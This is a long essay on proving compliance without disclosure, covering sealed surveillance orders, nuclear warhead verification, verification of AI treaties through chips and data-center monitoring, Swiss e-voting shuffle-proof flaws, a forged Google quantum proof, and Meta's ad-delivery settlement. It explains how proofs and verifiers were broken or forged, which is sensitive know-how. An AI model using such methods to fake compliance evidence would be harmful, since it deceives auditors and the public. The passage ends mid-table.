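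Keeping the records honest is a bigger problem. If an agency asks for more data than it has logged, the company can report it, and the agency can report a company that logs false information. But if the two collude, they can post nothing to the ledger. The system relies on trial judges to catch this by checking that evidence has the proper ledger entries. But many sealed orders never lead to charges, according to MIT News, and in those cases no trial judge would check.

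The proofs also depend on secret random numbers used once, when the system is set up. Anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, generate the numbers jointly, so that one honest participant is enough to prevent forgery. This should satisfy citizens who distrust the police but trust the courts, though it offers less to those who distrust the whole government.

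### Secret records and secret laws

In the surveillance system, the public knows the rules but cannot see how officials apply them. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) considers a harder case, in which the rules may be secret too. According to Frankle and colleagues, who include Goldwasser and Park, this earlier proposal concerns the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A court that meets in secret oversees surveillance under the act, and much of the data may stay inside intelligence agencies permanently.

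Secret law is a real problem. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, describes it as an entrenched part of American national security, with secret rules or legal interpretations behind terrorist watch lists, targeted killings and National Security Agency surveillance. However, when members of a cryptography mailing list discussed the proposal, Gutmann (2018) remarked in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* that researchers with a neat idea have to invent a problem for it to solve.

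In simplified form, the audit works like this. The court commits to a rule L, and the agency commits to a record R of what it did. Both commitments go on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that prevents anyone from back-dating an entry. The agency then proves the following statement:

The court's commitment contains a rule L, the agency's commitment contains a record R, and L(R) = "permitted".

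Suppose the court's secret rule allows an agency to collect a person's phone records only if she has called at least two listed suspects. The agency's record contains her calls and the list. Anyone can check the proof and conclude that the agency followed the rule, but nobody learns the rule, the list or her name. These stay hidden even from an opponent with unlimited computing power. In a variant of the scheme, an agency that breaks a rule can be made to pay a fee without revealing what it did.

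The proposals give different answers to the four questions:

| | Kroll and colleagues | Frankle and colleagues | Goldwasser and Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is proved | A policy and a person's data lead to the decision | A request matches a judge's order | A record satisfies a rule |
| About which object | The committed policy, data and decision | Whatever the parties logged | The committed record and rule |
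| Who can check | The public or the person affected | Anyone | Anyone |
| What can stay hidden | All three, unless a court orders disclosure | The order until it is unsealed, and the request perhaps forever | The record and the rule |

### Is it enough to know that officials obeyed?

If the rule L returns "permitted" for every record, the agency can always produce a valid proof, and a citizen cannot tell that proof from one about a strict rule. She learns that the agency obeyed the rule, but not whether she would accept the rule if she could read it.

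Goldwasser and Park open with a passage from Franz Kafka that expresses this objection well. The speaker lives under laws that a small group of nobles keeps secret. He is already convinced that the nobles apply the laws scrupulously, which is all a proof could show him, but he still finds it "extremely painful" to live under laws he does not know. Manes also treats public law as a basic premise of democratic accountability.

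The best reply is that citizens now have even less evidence than a proof would give them. Frankle and colleagues write that the public has no way of knowing what the foreign intelligence court is doing, or whether the agencies comply with its rules. A proof would at least let citizens rule out the possibility that an agency logged an action its own rule forbids. The court would gain more because, unlike citizens, it knows the rules. It has voiced concern that it cannot independently check whether agencies follow its orders.

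This reply holds if the only alternative is to disclose nothing and if someone other than the agency writes the rule, because an agency that writes its own can make it fit whatever it already does. The reply fails where the government could safely publish the rule and hide only the records, as the surveillance system does. There, a proof of compliance would give officials an excuse to keep the law secret. Rival states that accept limited proofs about their weapons can leave a bad agreement, but citizens are bound by a secret law whether or not they accept the proof.

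Some criteria do need to stay secret, such as the signs that trigger a tax audit. Kroll and colleagues note that an agency could still prove that a hidden policy uses certain information only for certain purposes, or that a decision would have been the same if the person's gender were reversed. Even without seeing the whole policy, citizens could then argue about which properties the government should have to prove. If the commitment had to be opened on a fixed date, they could judge the rest of the policy then.

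None of the three proposals appears to have been adopted. In August 2018, the surveillance system was a proof of concept, and MIT News reported that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges. Smith hoped court administrators would embrace it.

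## Nuclear warheads and AI treaties: inspection without disclosure

Unlike citizens bound by a secret law, rival states can refuse to comply until the other side proves that it is complying. The United States, for example, can keep its nuclear warheads until Russia proves that it is destroying its own. But neither country will show the other how its warheads work, so they may accept only an inspection that reveals nothing about the design.

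Past treaties between them mostly avoided this problem. They limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors could count by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) noted that a future treaty might also cover tactical weapons and warheads in storage. An inspector would then face a sealed container that the host country says holds a warhead. If it holds a dummy, the host could let her watch it being destroyed and keep the real weapon.

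Radiation measurements could expose a dummy warhead, but on a real warhead they would also reveal classified details. The usual solution is an information barrier, a machine that takes the measurements, analyzes them and shows only a green or red light. The host has to make sure the machine doesn't leak those details, and the inspector has to make sure the host hasn't tampered with it.

The two sides must also agree on what to check. A project by Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency between 1996 and 2002 checked attributes, such as whether an object contained a minimum mass of plutonium. A host who knows the minimum could remove any plutonium above it and still pass the check. A stricter method compares each object with a template, a reference warhead that both sides accept as real.

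### The protocol step by step

Glaser and colleagues wanted to compare two warheads without recording the secret measurements. They explain the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't tell what that number was.

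The warhead version uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and dense or thick parts block more of them, so the counts behind the object form an image of its interior. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors have no electronics that either side could hack, and the host can put bubbles in them before the inspection.

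The protocol became widely known through a paper in *Nature* in June 2014. A year earlier, Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the steps:

1. The two sides select a warhead at random from a deployment site to serve as the template. The host brings it and the test items to a dismantlement site in sealed containers, under procedures meant to rule out a swap on the way.
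2. They agree on a number N_max, the count that a detector would reach with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions that she wants to measure.
4. The host knows the design, so he can work out the expected count N_exp at each position. He secretly preloads a pair of detectors for each position with N_pre = N_max − N_exp bubbles and covers them so that nobody can see inside.
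5. The inspector decides which detector in each pair goes behind the template and which goes behind the test item.
6. The host exposes both objects to the same number of neutrons.
7. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the objects match, she finds N_pre + N_exp = N_max everywhere, apart from random variation.

### A match and a substituted part

Suppose N_max is 1,000 and the inspector chooses three positions. The host has replaced a dense part at the second position with a lighter metal, which lets through enough neutrons to produce 750 bubbles instead of 600.

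| Position | Expected from a real warhead | Preload | Total for a match | Total for the altered warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| 3 | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Neutron counts vary at random, typically by about the square root of the count, or 32 here. An excess of 150 is nearly five times that. The host also has to build the right amount of random variation into the preloads, or the size of that variation could reveal part of the secret.

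He could try to hide the swap by preloading one detector with 250 bubbles, since 250 + 750 = 1,000. This works only if the inspector puts that detector behind the altered warhead. If she puts it behind the template, the template shows 850 and the altered warhead shows 1,150. Rigging both detectors would not help, because the template would then always show 850. He therefore has a one in two chance of avoiding detection in each round, and a one in 32 chance of avoiding detection in all five. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

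Glaser and colleagues guarantee secrecy only to a host who follows the rules. In that case, the inspector learns only that the objects match, since she already knew to expect 1,000 bubbles. If the host cheats, she learns something about the two objects from the extra 150 bubbles.

### Tests without warheads

Glaser and colleagues first tested the method in a computer simulation. They modeled the British Test Object, a ball about 19 centimeters across with rings of tungsten, steel and other materials, and replaced the tungsten with lead. They set the alarm to wrongly flag 5% of genuine objects, which inspectors would then retest. With 60 to 65 detectors, the best statistical test missed the lead less than 1% of the time.

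In 2016, researchers reported a physical demonstration at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Two-inch cubes of aluminum and steel under a black hood stood in for the warhead, with a row of seven bubble detectors behind them. The team preloaded the detectors for one reference pattern of cubes, then tested five patterns. It measured each pattern ten times and added up the counts, which gave an N_max of 1,191.

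The matching pattern produced a flat result, with no more scatter than chance would explain. The team easily detected three altered patterns: one reversed from left to right, one with an extra steel cube, and one with a steel cube missing. In the subtlest fake, an aluminum cube replaced a steel one. A genuine object would deviate as much as this fake did about once in 77 tests, so whether the fake fails depends on the threshold the two sides set.

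The demonstration, which used no nuclear material, supports the physics of the method on simple objects at one angle and one neutron energy. The team prepared every preload for the reference pattern, so nobody tried to cheat by rigging the detectors. Mobility Engineering Technology's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb* describes a different method from MIT, in which a physical filter scrambles the beam before it reaches the detector. The MIT team also used stand-ins made of molybdenum and tungsten.

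### Why the template matters

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a 2015 review from the U.S. nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, that the protocol proves only that objects are alike. A set of empty containers would also match. The inspector needs some other reason to believe that the template is a warhead, and the review panel saw no way to avoid this requirement.

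Taking the template from a deployed missile helps show that it is a real warhead, since a state that relies on its missiles has little reason to arm them with dummies. Princeton University describes a variant in which inspectors measure many warheads, including some they pick from deployed missiles. If at least some of the ones from missiles are real and all the objects match, all of them are real. In the basic version, the template has to be present at every later inspection, and someone has to guard it between inspections in a way that satisfies both sides.

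The panel also worried about honest mistakes. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would read the preloads of 700, 400 and 550 and subtract each from 1,000 to obtain the secret image. A slightly misaligned warhead would leak a little information at its edges, and small errors could add up over many inspections. Even a test to show that the equipment rejects fakes would probably reveal something. One remedy is to mix up the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so the inspector cannot tell where each count came from. The panel was not sure this would hide everything.

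No treaty appears to have used the protocol. In April 2015, the American Physical Society reported in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that there had been little progress since the *Nature* paper, and little need for it. Goldston called the situation "Wait and Hurry Up".

### What states would prove about AI

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could use simpler neutron measurements to tell missile types apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this example and argues that AI has no comparable measurement, because no existing method can reliably detect a harmful system before it does harm.

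Proposals for AI treaties therefore concentrate on how states use their chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, consider rules for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. A treaty might require developers to test whether a model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction before they release it widely. Each state would declare its large computing clusters and what it ran on them, and its rival would check four claims:

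- The declared training and use of models took place as described.
- The models, data and code have the properties that the treaty requires.
- The declared clusters did no other large jobs.
- The state has no large clusters that it failed to declare.

A cheat would attack whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the weakest check limits the whole system.

The declarations would include the models' weights, training data and code, but the rival's officials would not read them. One proposal is to check them in a small computing facility with two sets of guards. The inspecting state would supply and run the computers inside, while the inspected state would control everything that leaves the building, so that ideally only a verdict on compliance gets out.

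An enclave could do the same job without a special building, as in the test of Google's Gemini model. But two rival states may not trust the same chip maker. The inspected state could also physically tamper with the chips, because they sit in its data center. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave and related security technologies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a separate device to AI chips to act as the trusted third party, because an institution that every major power would trust is hard to find.

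Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid any processor that both sides must trust. Their device would sit on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world, and send the inspecting state only hashes of the traffic. The inspecting state could later pick some hashes at random and demand the original data, which would go to a separate facility for checking. If a state had misreported a fraction p of its records, then k random checks would catch it with probability

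1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. The design would make it hard to smuggle out the results of a secret job, but it would not directly stop the job from running. It also relies on physical monitoring to ensure no other cable leaves the building.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace some of these facilities. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes one kind of proof that shows how well a committed model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses, and the work required does not grow with the length of the training. This proof would not show which data went into the model or how much computing power the state used. To show those, the state would have to prove the training itself, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an earlier finding that zero-knowledge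 proofs are too inefficient for this at large scale.

### How ready the tools are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A rating of "requires R&D" means that a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype.

| What a state would prove | What its rival would not see | Ansari's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Its chips did only the declared work | The content of that work | Physical inspection is deployable now, but meters built into chips require R&D |
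| A declared training run produced a model | The weights, data and code | Proof of training requires R&D |
| A model passed an agreed test | The weights | Enclave attestation at the level a treaty needs requires R&D |

So the tools that treaties need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. In April 2026, Ansari described international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. Baker and colleagues expect that states can get around the technical checks until research makes substantial progress. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other enforces the rules on its own companies.

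The methods closest to being ready rely on people. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work alongside the technical checks. These methods would matter even more if a treaty restricted research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight high-end chips, or the equivalent, for about half of the innovations behind two leading models. Inspecting large data centers would not reliably find projects that small. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, including search warrants and resident auditors, and warns that some are not ready and others may be undesirable.

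### What citizens would learn

Citizens of either state would learn very little from these inspections. The record of a warhead inspection, like a film of the needle game, would convince nobody who had not taken part. Marleau and colleagues note that third parties may want confirmation that the two sides are not colluding to fake the results, but the protocol does not provide it. Third parties would be equally unable to rule out collusion behind a verdict from a sealed AI facility.

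Baker and colleagues offer a partial substitute. A third country without much of an intelligence service could trust the United States to check China, and China to check the United States, because each has an interest in catching the other. A citizen could reason the same way. A rival's check gives her better grounds for trust than her own government's proof about its own conduct, because the rival has no wish to protect that government from embarrassment. The reasoning fails if both governments want to hide the same thing, or if both prefer an easy test so that they can keep building.

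Citizens can benefit from inspections they never see. If two states will disarm only when each is sure the other is disarming too, reliable inspections leave both populations facing fewer warheads. Publishing the measurements would make people less safe, because the data could help others build a bomb. The same argument applies to an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon, provided the treaty's test can detect that capability.

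This argument depends on the claim that states would otherwise refuse inspection, and history supports that claim only in part. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, with no right of refusal, although Scher adds that no state has yet used this power. States have therefore agreed to reveal a good deal when they wanted a treaty. Baker and colleagues find that protecting trade secrets has mattered less in such negotiations than preventing leaks that create serious security risks.

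An AI company also has less power to refuse inspection than a nuclear state does. A state can stay out of a treaty, but a government can legally require a company to submit to inspection. So a company that wants to give regulators only a privacy-preserving proof can't rely on the warhead argument alone. It would have to show that disclosure would do similar harm, or that the government has no practical way to compel disclosure.

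A rival country's inspection would also leave out much that citizens care about. China has little reason to check whether an American model treats loan applicants in Ohio fairly, and the United States may not ask whether a Chinese model helps the police track dissidents. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power. They recommend limiting verification to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

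States could also use these tools to give the public more information. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify, for example, a rule that states publicly disclose all frontier models, along with the computing power used to train them or their test results. Each state could then check the other's published figures against the models while the weights stayed secret, so citizens would get figures that a rival had tried to disprove.

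## The Swiss Post voting system and other proofs that could be forged

The designs so far depend on soundness, the property that nobody can make a valid proof of a false statement. Cryptographers can prove a protocol sound on paper, but programmers still have to implement it in software. In 2019, researchers who read the software of a Swiss internet voting system found that the people running an election could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed verification.

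Switzerland has run trials of internet voting since 2004. Swiss Post, the national postal service, launched a system in 2016 with software from the Barcelona company Scytl. Four cantons were using it by early 2019. Swiss Post then sought approval for a new version that cantons could offer to all their voters. By law, the new version had to let auditors verify the count mathematically, and Swiss Post had to publish the source code.

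### Why the votes need shuffling

A voting website has to know who is voting, so that nobody votes twice. If officials decrypted the votes in order of arrival, they could work out how each person had voted. The Swiss system therefore passed the encrypted votes through four servers in turn, according to the technology news site Motherboard. Each server shuffled and re-encrypted the votes, so that nobody could match the votes coming out with the votes going in.

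Re-encryption changes how a vote looks without changing its content. The system encrypted a vote m as a pair of numbers:

(g^r, m · K^r)

Here g is a fixed public number, K is the election's public key and r is a random number. A server without access to m or r can generate another random number s, then multiply the first part by g^s and the second by K^s. This gives a new encryption of the same vote, with r + s in place of r.

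If all arithmetic is done with remainders after division by 23, and g = 2 and K = 8, a vote encoded as 6 might arrive as (4, 16) and leave as (18, 9). The private key is 3, because 2^3 = 8. Officials decrypt a pair by dividing its second number by the cube of its first, which gives 6 for both pairs.

Because nobody can match the outgoing votes with the incoming ones, whoever controls a server could replace a vote undetected. Each server must therefore supply a zero-knowledge proof that the outgoing votes are the incoming votes, re-encrypted and reordered. The proof reveals neither the order nor the random numbers used for re-encryption. Cryptographers call this a verifiable shuffle.

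### Parameters without a trapdoor

Swiss Post's system used a shuffle proof designed by Stephanie Bayer and Jens Groth. The server first commits to the order in which it shuffled the votes, and later steps test that order, so the server must not be able to change it in between. The commitment is a longer version of Pedersen's formula:

C = H^r · G1^a1 · G2^a2 · … · Gn^an

The numbers a1 to an describe the order, r is random, and H and G1 to Gn are fixed elements of a large group.

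*Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) explains that this commitment binds only if nobody knows how the fixed elements are related. Suppose a cheater knows that G1 = H^3 and G2 = H^5. If she commits to the order (1, 2) with r = 4, she gets H^17, because 4 + 3·1 + 5·2 = 17. But the list (1, 1) with r = 9 also gives H^17, because 9 + 3·1 + 5·1 = 17. That list isn't a valid order, since it uses the first vote twice and drops the second. The exponents 3 and 5 are a trapdoor, a secret that lets its holder open the commitment to whatever she likes.

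A standard way to prevent this is for the designers to hash a public text, such as the name of the election, and convert the output into a group element. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody learns an exponent from it.

### What outsiders found in the code

Swiss Post's software instead created each element by choosing a random exponent and raising a fixed number to that power. The exponent was the trapdoor. Each server generated its own elements, so it briefly held the exponents it could have used to forge its own proof. Auditors had no way to confirm that the server had erased them.

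Lewis and her colleagues produced false proofs that passed verification, and published them so that others could check. They described two ways to cheat:

- Whoever controls the first server replaces votes for which they know the random numbers used in the encryption. They could get these from infected voters' computers or because of a weak random number generator.
- Whoever controls the last server changes votes without any such leak, but only if somebody has set up the election in a particular way.

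Exposing the cheating required both the operators to generate the elements in a way that left evidence and the auditors to check that evidence. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni found the same flaw independently. Lewis and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had planted it, but noted that a deliberate backdoor would work best if it looked like an accident.

*How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes further flaws, including one in the servers' proof that they had decrypted the votes correctly. The proof used a hash in place of a verifier's questions. The hash should cover the whole statement being proved, so that any change to the statement changes the questions. The software left part of the statement out of the hash, so a cheat could prepare the answers first and then choose a false statement to fit them. The paper demonstrates an attack that would turn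 selected votes into nonsense. This would probably arouse suspicion, but the proof would still pass.

The same mistake undermined the check that voters made themselves. Each voter received a paper sheet with a secret code for every option and compared the code for their choice with the one on the screen. An infected computer could submit a nonsense vote and still display the right code.

Another attack needed no false proof. The facts that the voter's computer had to prove were not enough to establish that the vote was properly formed. Correcting the cryptography would not have fixed this, because the designers had required too little to be proved.

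### The earlier reviews

Swiss Post said the auditing firm KPMG had audited the system three times, but it never published the reports, according to Motherboard. Scytl said outside cryptographers had examined its protocols. It had also written a formal proof of the system's security, which assumed that the shuffle was sound. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof's logic was wrong, but its conclusion failed because that assumption was false.

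Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* described the code the company had published on February 7, 2019, as certified. The flaw in the shuffle became public 33 days after the code was published. Swiss Post also said the error had come to light in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it, an account Scytl (2019) disputed. Haines and colleagues later learned that the software already contained code for generating the elements properly but did not use it. As far as they know, no official auditor had noticed.

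Swiss Post had also invited hackers to attack the system for four weeks, and more than 3,000 took part. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) reported that nobody had hacked the electronic ballot box. The test produced 16 minor findings, while people who read the source code found the critical errors. The test measured how hard it was for outsiders to break in, but the shuffle proof was meant to detect tampering by insiders.

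To get the code officially, researchers had to agree not to publish any flaw for at least 45 days after reporting it. Somebody put the code online without this condition, and Lewis and her colleagues used that copy, so they were free to publish as soon as Swiss Post had confirmed the flaw.

### The response in Switzerland and Australia

Swiss Post accepted the finding and had Scytl correct the code, but stressed that an attacker would have needed control of its secured computers and help from several insiders. Lewis told Motherboard that this response concealed the real problem, because Swiss Post itself was "the primary threat actor". The law supports Lewis's view, since it required the count to be verifiable even if only one server-side component was honest.

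The Federal Chancellery, which authorizes electronic voting, announced in *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) that the system did not meet the legal requirements. Later that month, the Federal Chancellery (2019) confirmed that the flaw in the voters' codes also affected the system already in use. Swiss Post withdrew that system from the May 19 vote and abandoned it in July. The Chancellery had no indication that anyone had manipulated earlier votes.

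The Australian state of New South Wales also used Scytl's software but had not opened its code to public review. After the Swiss findings, the state's election officials had to install an emergency patch during an election, according to Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*. Haines and colleagues think the flaws would probably have gone unnoticed in New South Wales if Swiss law had not required publication.

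They also found the trapdoor problem in several other software libraries for shuffling votes. One library offered both a safe and an unsafe way to generate the elements. The real elections they knew of had used the safe way, but in most cases changing about three lines of code would have switched the system to the unsafe one.

### The new disclosure rules

An official review, the Federal Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020), concluded that the existing checks "were not effective enough". Under the old rules, the cantons or the system's operator commissioned the certification. The Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022) explains the rules that replaced them:

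- The Chancellery commissions most examinations and publishes the results.
- The cantons must ensure that the public can see the source code, the known flaws and evidence that the running programs came from that code.
- Anyone can download the code without registering, run it and publish what they find.
- The code's owner can ask researchers to delay publishing a flaw, but cannot sue them for refusing unless they also use the code commercially or in a live system.
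- Researchers who report useful security flaws receive payment.

The cantons may still withhold documents where freedom-of-information or data-protection law justifies it, and they need not publish the code of widely used products such as operating systems. The new rules also limited electronic voting to 30 percent of a canton's voters and 10 percent of the national electorate, not counting Swiss citizens abroad and some voters with disabilities.

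A report to the Chancellery by the Bern University of Applied Sciences (2026) covers new issues the university found when it examined four releases of the software in 2025. A one-time certificate would have missed any problems those releases introduced.

### Google's hidden quantum circuits

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to conceal a possible method by which a large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects most cryptocurrencies. Broughton, Bergamaschi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that this would take fewer than 1,200 logical qubits (the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory) and fewer than 90 million Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive type of operation).

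Publishing the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the quantum computer, could help attackers, but an estimate without evidence could cause needless panic about cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* therefore offered a zero-knowledge proof in place of the circuits. SecurityWeek reported that Google developed this approach with the American government and proposed it as a model for others.

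To make the proof, Google wrote and published a program that runs a circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checks the answers and counts the resources the circuit uses. The proof shows that a hidden circuit passed these checks within stated limits. That circuit performs only one operation in the attack, adding two points on an elliptic curve, so the proof supports the estimate for the whole attack but does not fully establish it.

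About two weeks later, a security firm published a better result, which it had forged. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) compares the figures:

| Upper limit in the proof | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
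| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

The firm had made no advance in quantum computing. Google's program failed to count some operations if the input was malformed, and it accepted others that no quantum computer can perform. The forged proof passed Google's original verification, and nothing in its cryptography distinguished it from a proof of a real breakthrough. An expert would probably have doubted a count of zero Toffoli gates, but the firm could have claimed a more believable number.

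The cryptography correctly certified that the program had run and produced those figures, but the figures were wrong because the program was faulty. Google corrected the program, and Trail of Bits said that Google's scientific claims still stood. The person who forged the proof said he could find the faults only because Google had released the program and clear instructions for making a proof.

He also doubted that such proofs should permanently replace publication. Security researchers commonly publish the details of a vulnerability about 30 days after a fix becomes available, and publication helps defenders. Other scientists cannot improve on a circuit they have not seen.

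### Weaknesses that the public cannot check

In their joint statement of December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed much less about the cryptographic weaknesses and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. The companies had told the American government first. The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The public can rely only on what the companies and the agencies say.

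A proof like Google's would not have been an easy substitute, because its public statement would have had to identify the weak algorithm, and that alone could have shown attackers where to look. This is a reason for temporary secrecy, though it weakens as people switch to safer algorithms. The companies could publish a cryptographic commitment to their findings, which would reveal nothing now, and open it after the switch so that everyone could check what they had known in December.

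### Secret inputs and secret verifiers

A zero-knowledge proof can keep an input secret, such as the order of the votes or Google's circuit. But it does not let outsiders detect a fault in the statement being proved, or in the verifier (the program that decides whether a proof passes), if these are secret too. The Swiss and Google faults were in the programs and parameters used with the secret inputs, and outsiders could find them without learning how anyone had voted or how Google's circuit worked.

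| Case | What stayed secret | What outsiders could examine | Who exposed the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Post | The order of the votes | The code, from February 2019 | Outside researchers |
| New South Wales | The order of the votes and the code | Related code published in Switzerland | Researchers reading the Swiss code |
| Google | The circuits | The checking program | A security firm |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | The algorithms affected and the methods | Nothing | Outsiders cannot look for any |

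Publishing a verifier can help forgers, as it did in Google's case. But the party making a proof normally has the software already and often has the strongest motive to cheat. Haines and colleagues argue that where the law does not support open analysis, only people who want to exploit a flaw have an incentive to look for one.

A designer can also make part of the statement a secret input, as Goldwasser and Park did with surveillance rules. Even if the verification software were open, citizens could not see the part of the statement they most want to judge.

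An AI developer can keep its weights secret while the threshold, the grading program and the verification software are public from the start. A regulator that withholds its test questions until after the test can publish a commitment to them beforehand. The same division between secret inputs and public software applies to zero-knowledge proofs about machine-learning models and to enclaves, where outsiders need to read the software that handles the secret.

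Publication works only if competent people have time to read what is published. The Swiss code was so convoluted that it contained a safe procedure that went unused, and Haines and colleagues inspected only a small fraction of the code. The Chancellery now considers it appropriate to publish about six months before a system's planned use.

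## Meta's advertising: certified fairness and excluded researchers

Researchers found the flaws in the Swiss voting system by reading its code. They can't do the same with Facebook because its owner, Meta, doesn't publish the machine-learning models that choose who sees each ad. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case by promising to change how these models deliver housing ads, and an outside reviewer later certified that Meta had met the agreed targets. In 2021, Meta had shut out academics studying political ads, saying it had to protect users' privacy.

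The two episodes show in practice what critics of compliance proofs fear, that companies can use certificates to look accountable without being so and can use privacy as a pretext for avoiding scrutiny. Neither episode involved a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave.

### The housing settlement

A landlord can ask Facebook to show an ad to every adult in a city, yet most of the people who see it may be white. Facebook's software predicts how likely each person is to respond, and these predictions can skew delivery by race or sex even if the landlord didn't intend it. Journalists and academics had documented these skews for years before the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the suit as the government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under that act.

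Meta settled immediately and denied wrongdoing. It paid $115,054, the largest penalty the act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's summary. It also stopped using one targeting tool for housing ads and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would bring the racial and sex makeup of the people who saw a housing ad closer to that of the people who could have seen it. The complaint had also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, familial status and national origin, which VRS does not address.

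### How the system changes who sees an ad

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, pieced together the workings of VRS from the settlement, Meta's own papers and the reviewer's reports:

1. VRS takes a sample of the people who fit the advertiser's chosen audience and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. These people represent the eligible audience.
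2. It takes each person's sex from their profile. Meta keeps no record of race, so VRS estimates it from surname and zip code, using a standard statistical method and a probability threshold of 50 percent.
3. Once the ad is running, VRS repeatedly counts the impressions that go to each group. An impression is one showing of the ad to one person. VRS adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can use them to work out an individual's estimated race.
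4. It compares each group's share of the impressions with its share of the eligible audience, and changes the ad's bids to narrow the gap.

The settlement calls this gap the variance, although it is not what statisticians mean by the word:

variance = ½ × (|e₁ − d₁| + |e₂ − d₂| + …)

Here e₁ is the first group's share of the eligible audience, and d₁ is its share of the ad's impressions. People who have recently seen more ads count for more in e₁. Suppose the eligible audience for an apartment ad is 20 percent Black, 15 percent Hispanic, 55 percent white and 10 percent other, and the impressions are split 12, 13, 66 and 9 percent in the same order. The differences are 8, 2, 11 and 1, and half their sum is 11. Meta would have to move 11 of every 100 impressions from one group to another to match the eligible audience.

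The bids matter because Facebook holds an auction whenever it can show somebody an ad. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × chance that the person responds + quality score

If the apartment ad has a bid of 2, a 5 percent chance of a response and a quality score of 0.03, its total value is 0.13, and it loses to a rival with 0.15. VRS can multiply the bid by 1.5, which raises the total to 0.18, and the ad wins. The component that decides whether to raise or lower the bid receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person, but not the person's race or sex. It has learned from past data which change is likely to help. Meta does not tell advertisers what VRS has done to their bids.

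### What the reviewer certified

In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within 5 or 10 percent. The targets rose during 2023. For race, at least 69.7 percent of ads with 300 or more impressions had to have a variance within 10 percent by April, and 80.1 percent by December.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August of that year:

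| Measure | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Certified | Target, ads with more than 1,000 | Certified |
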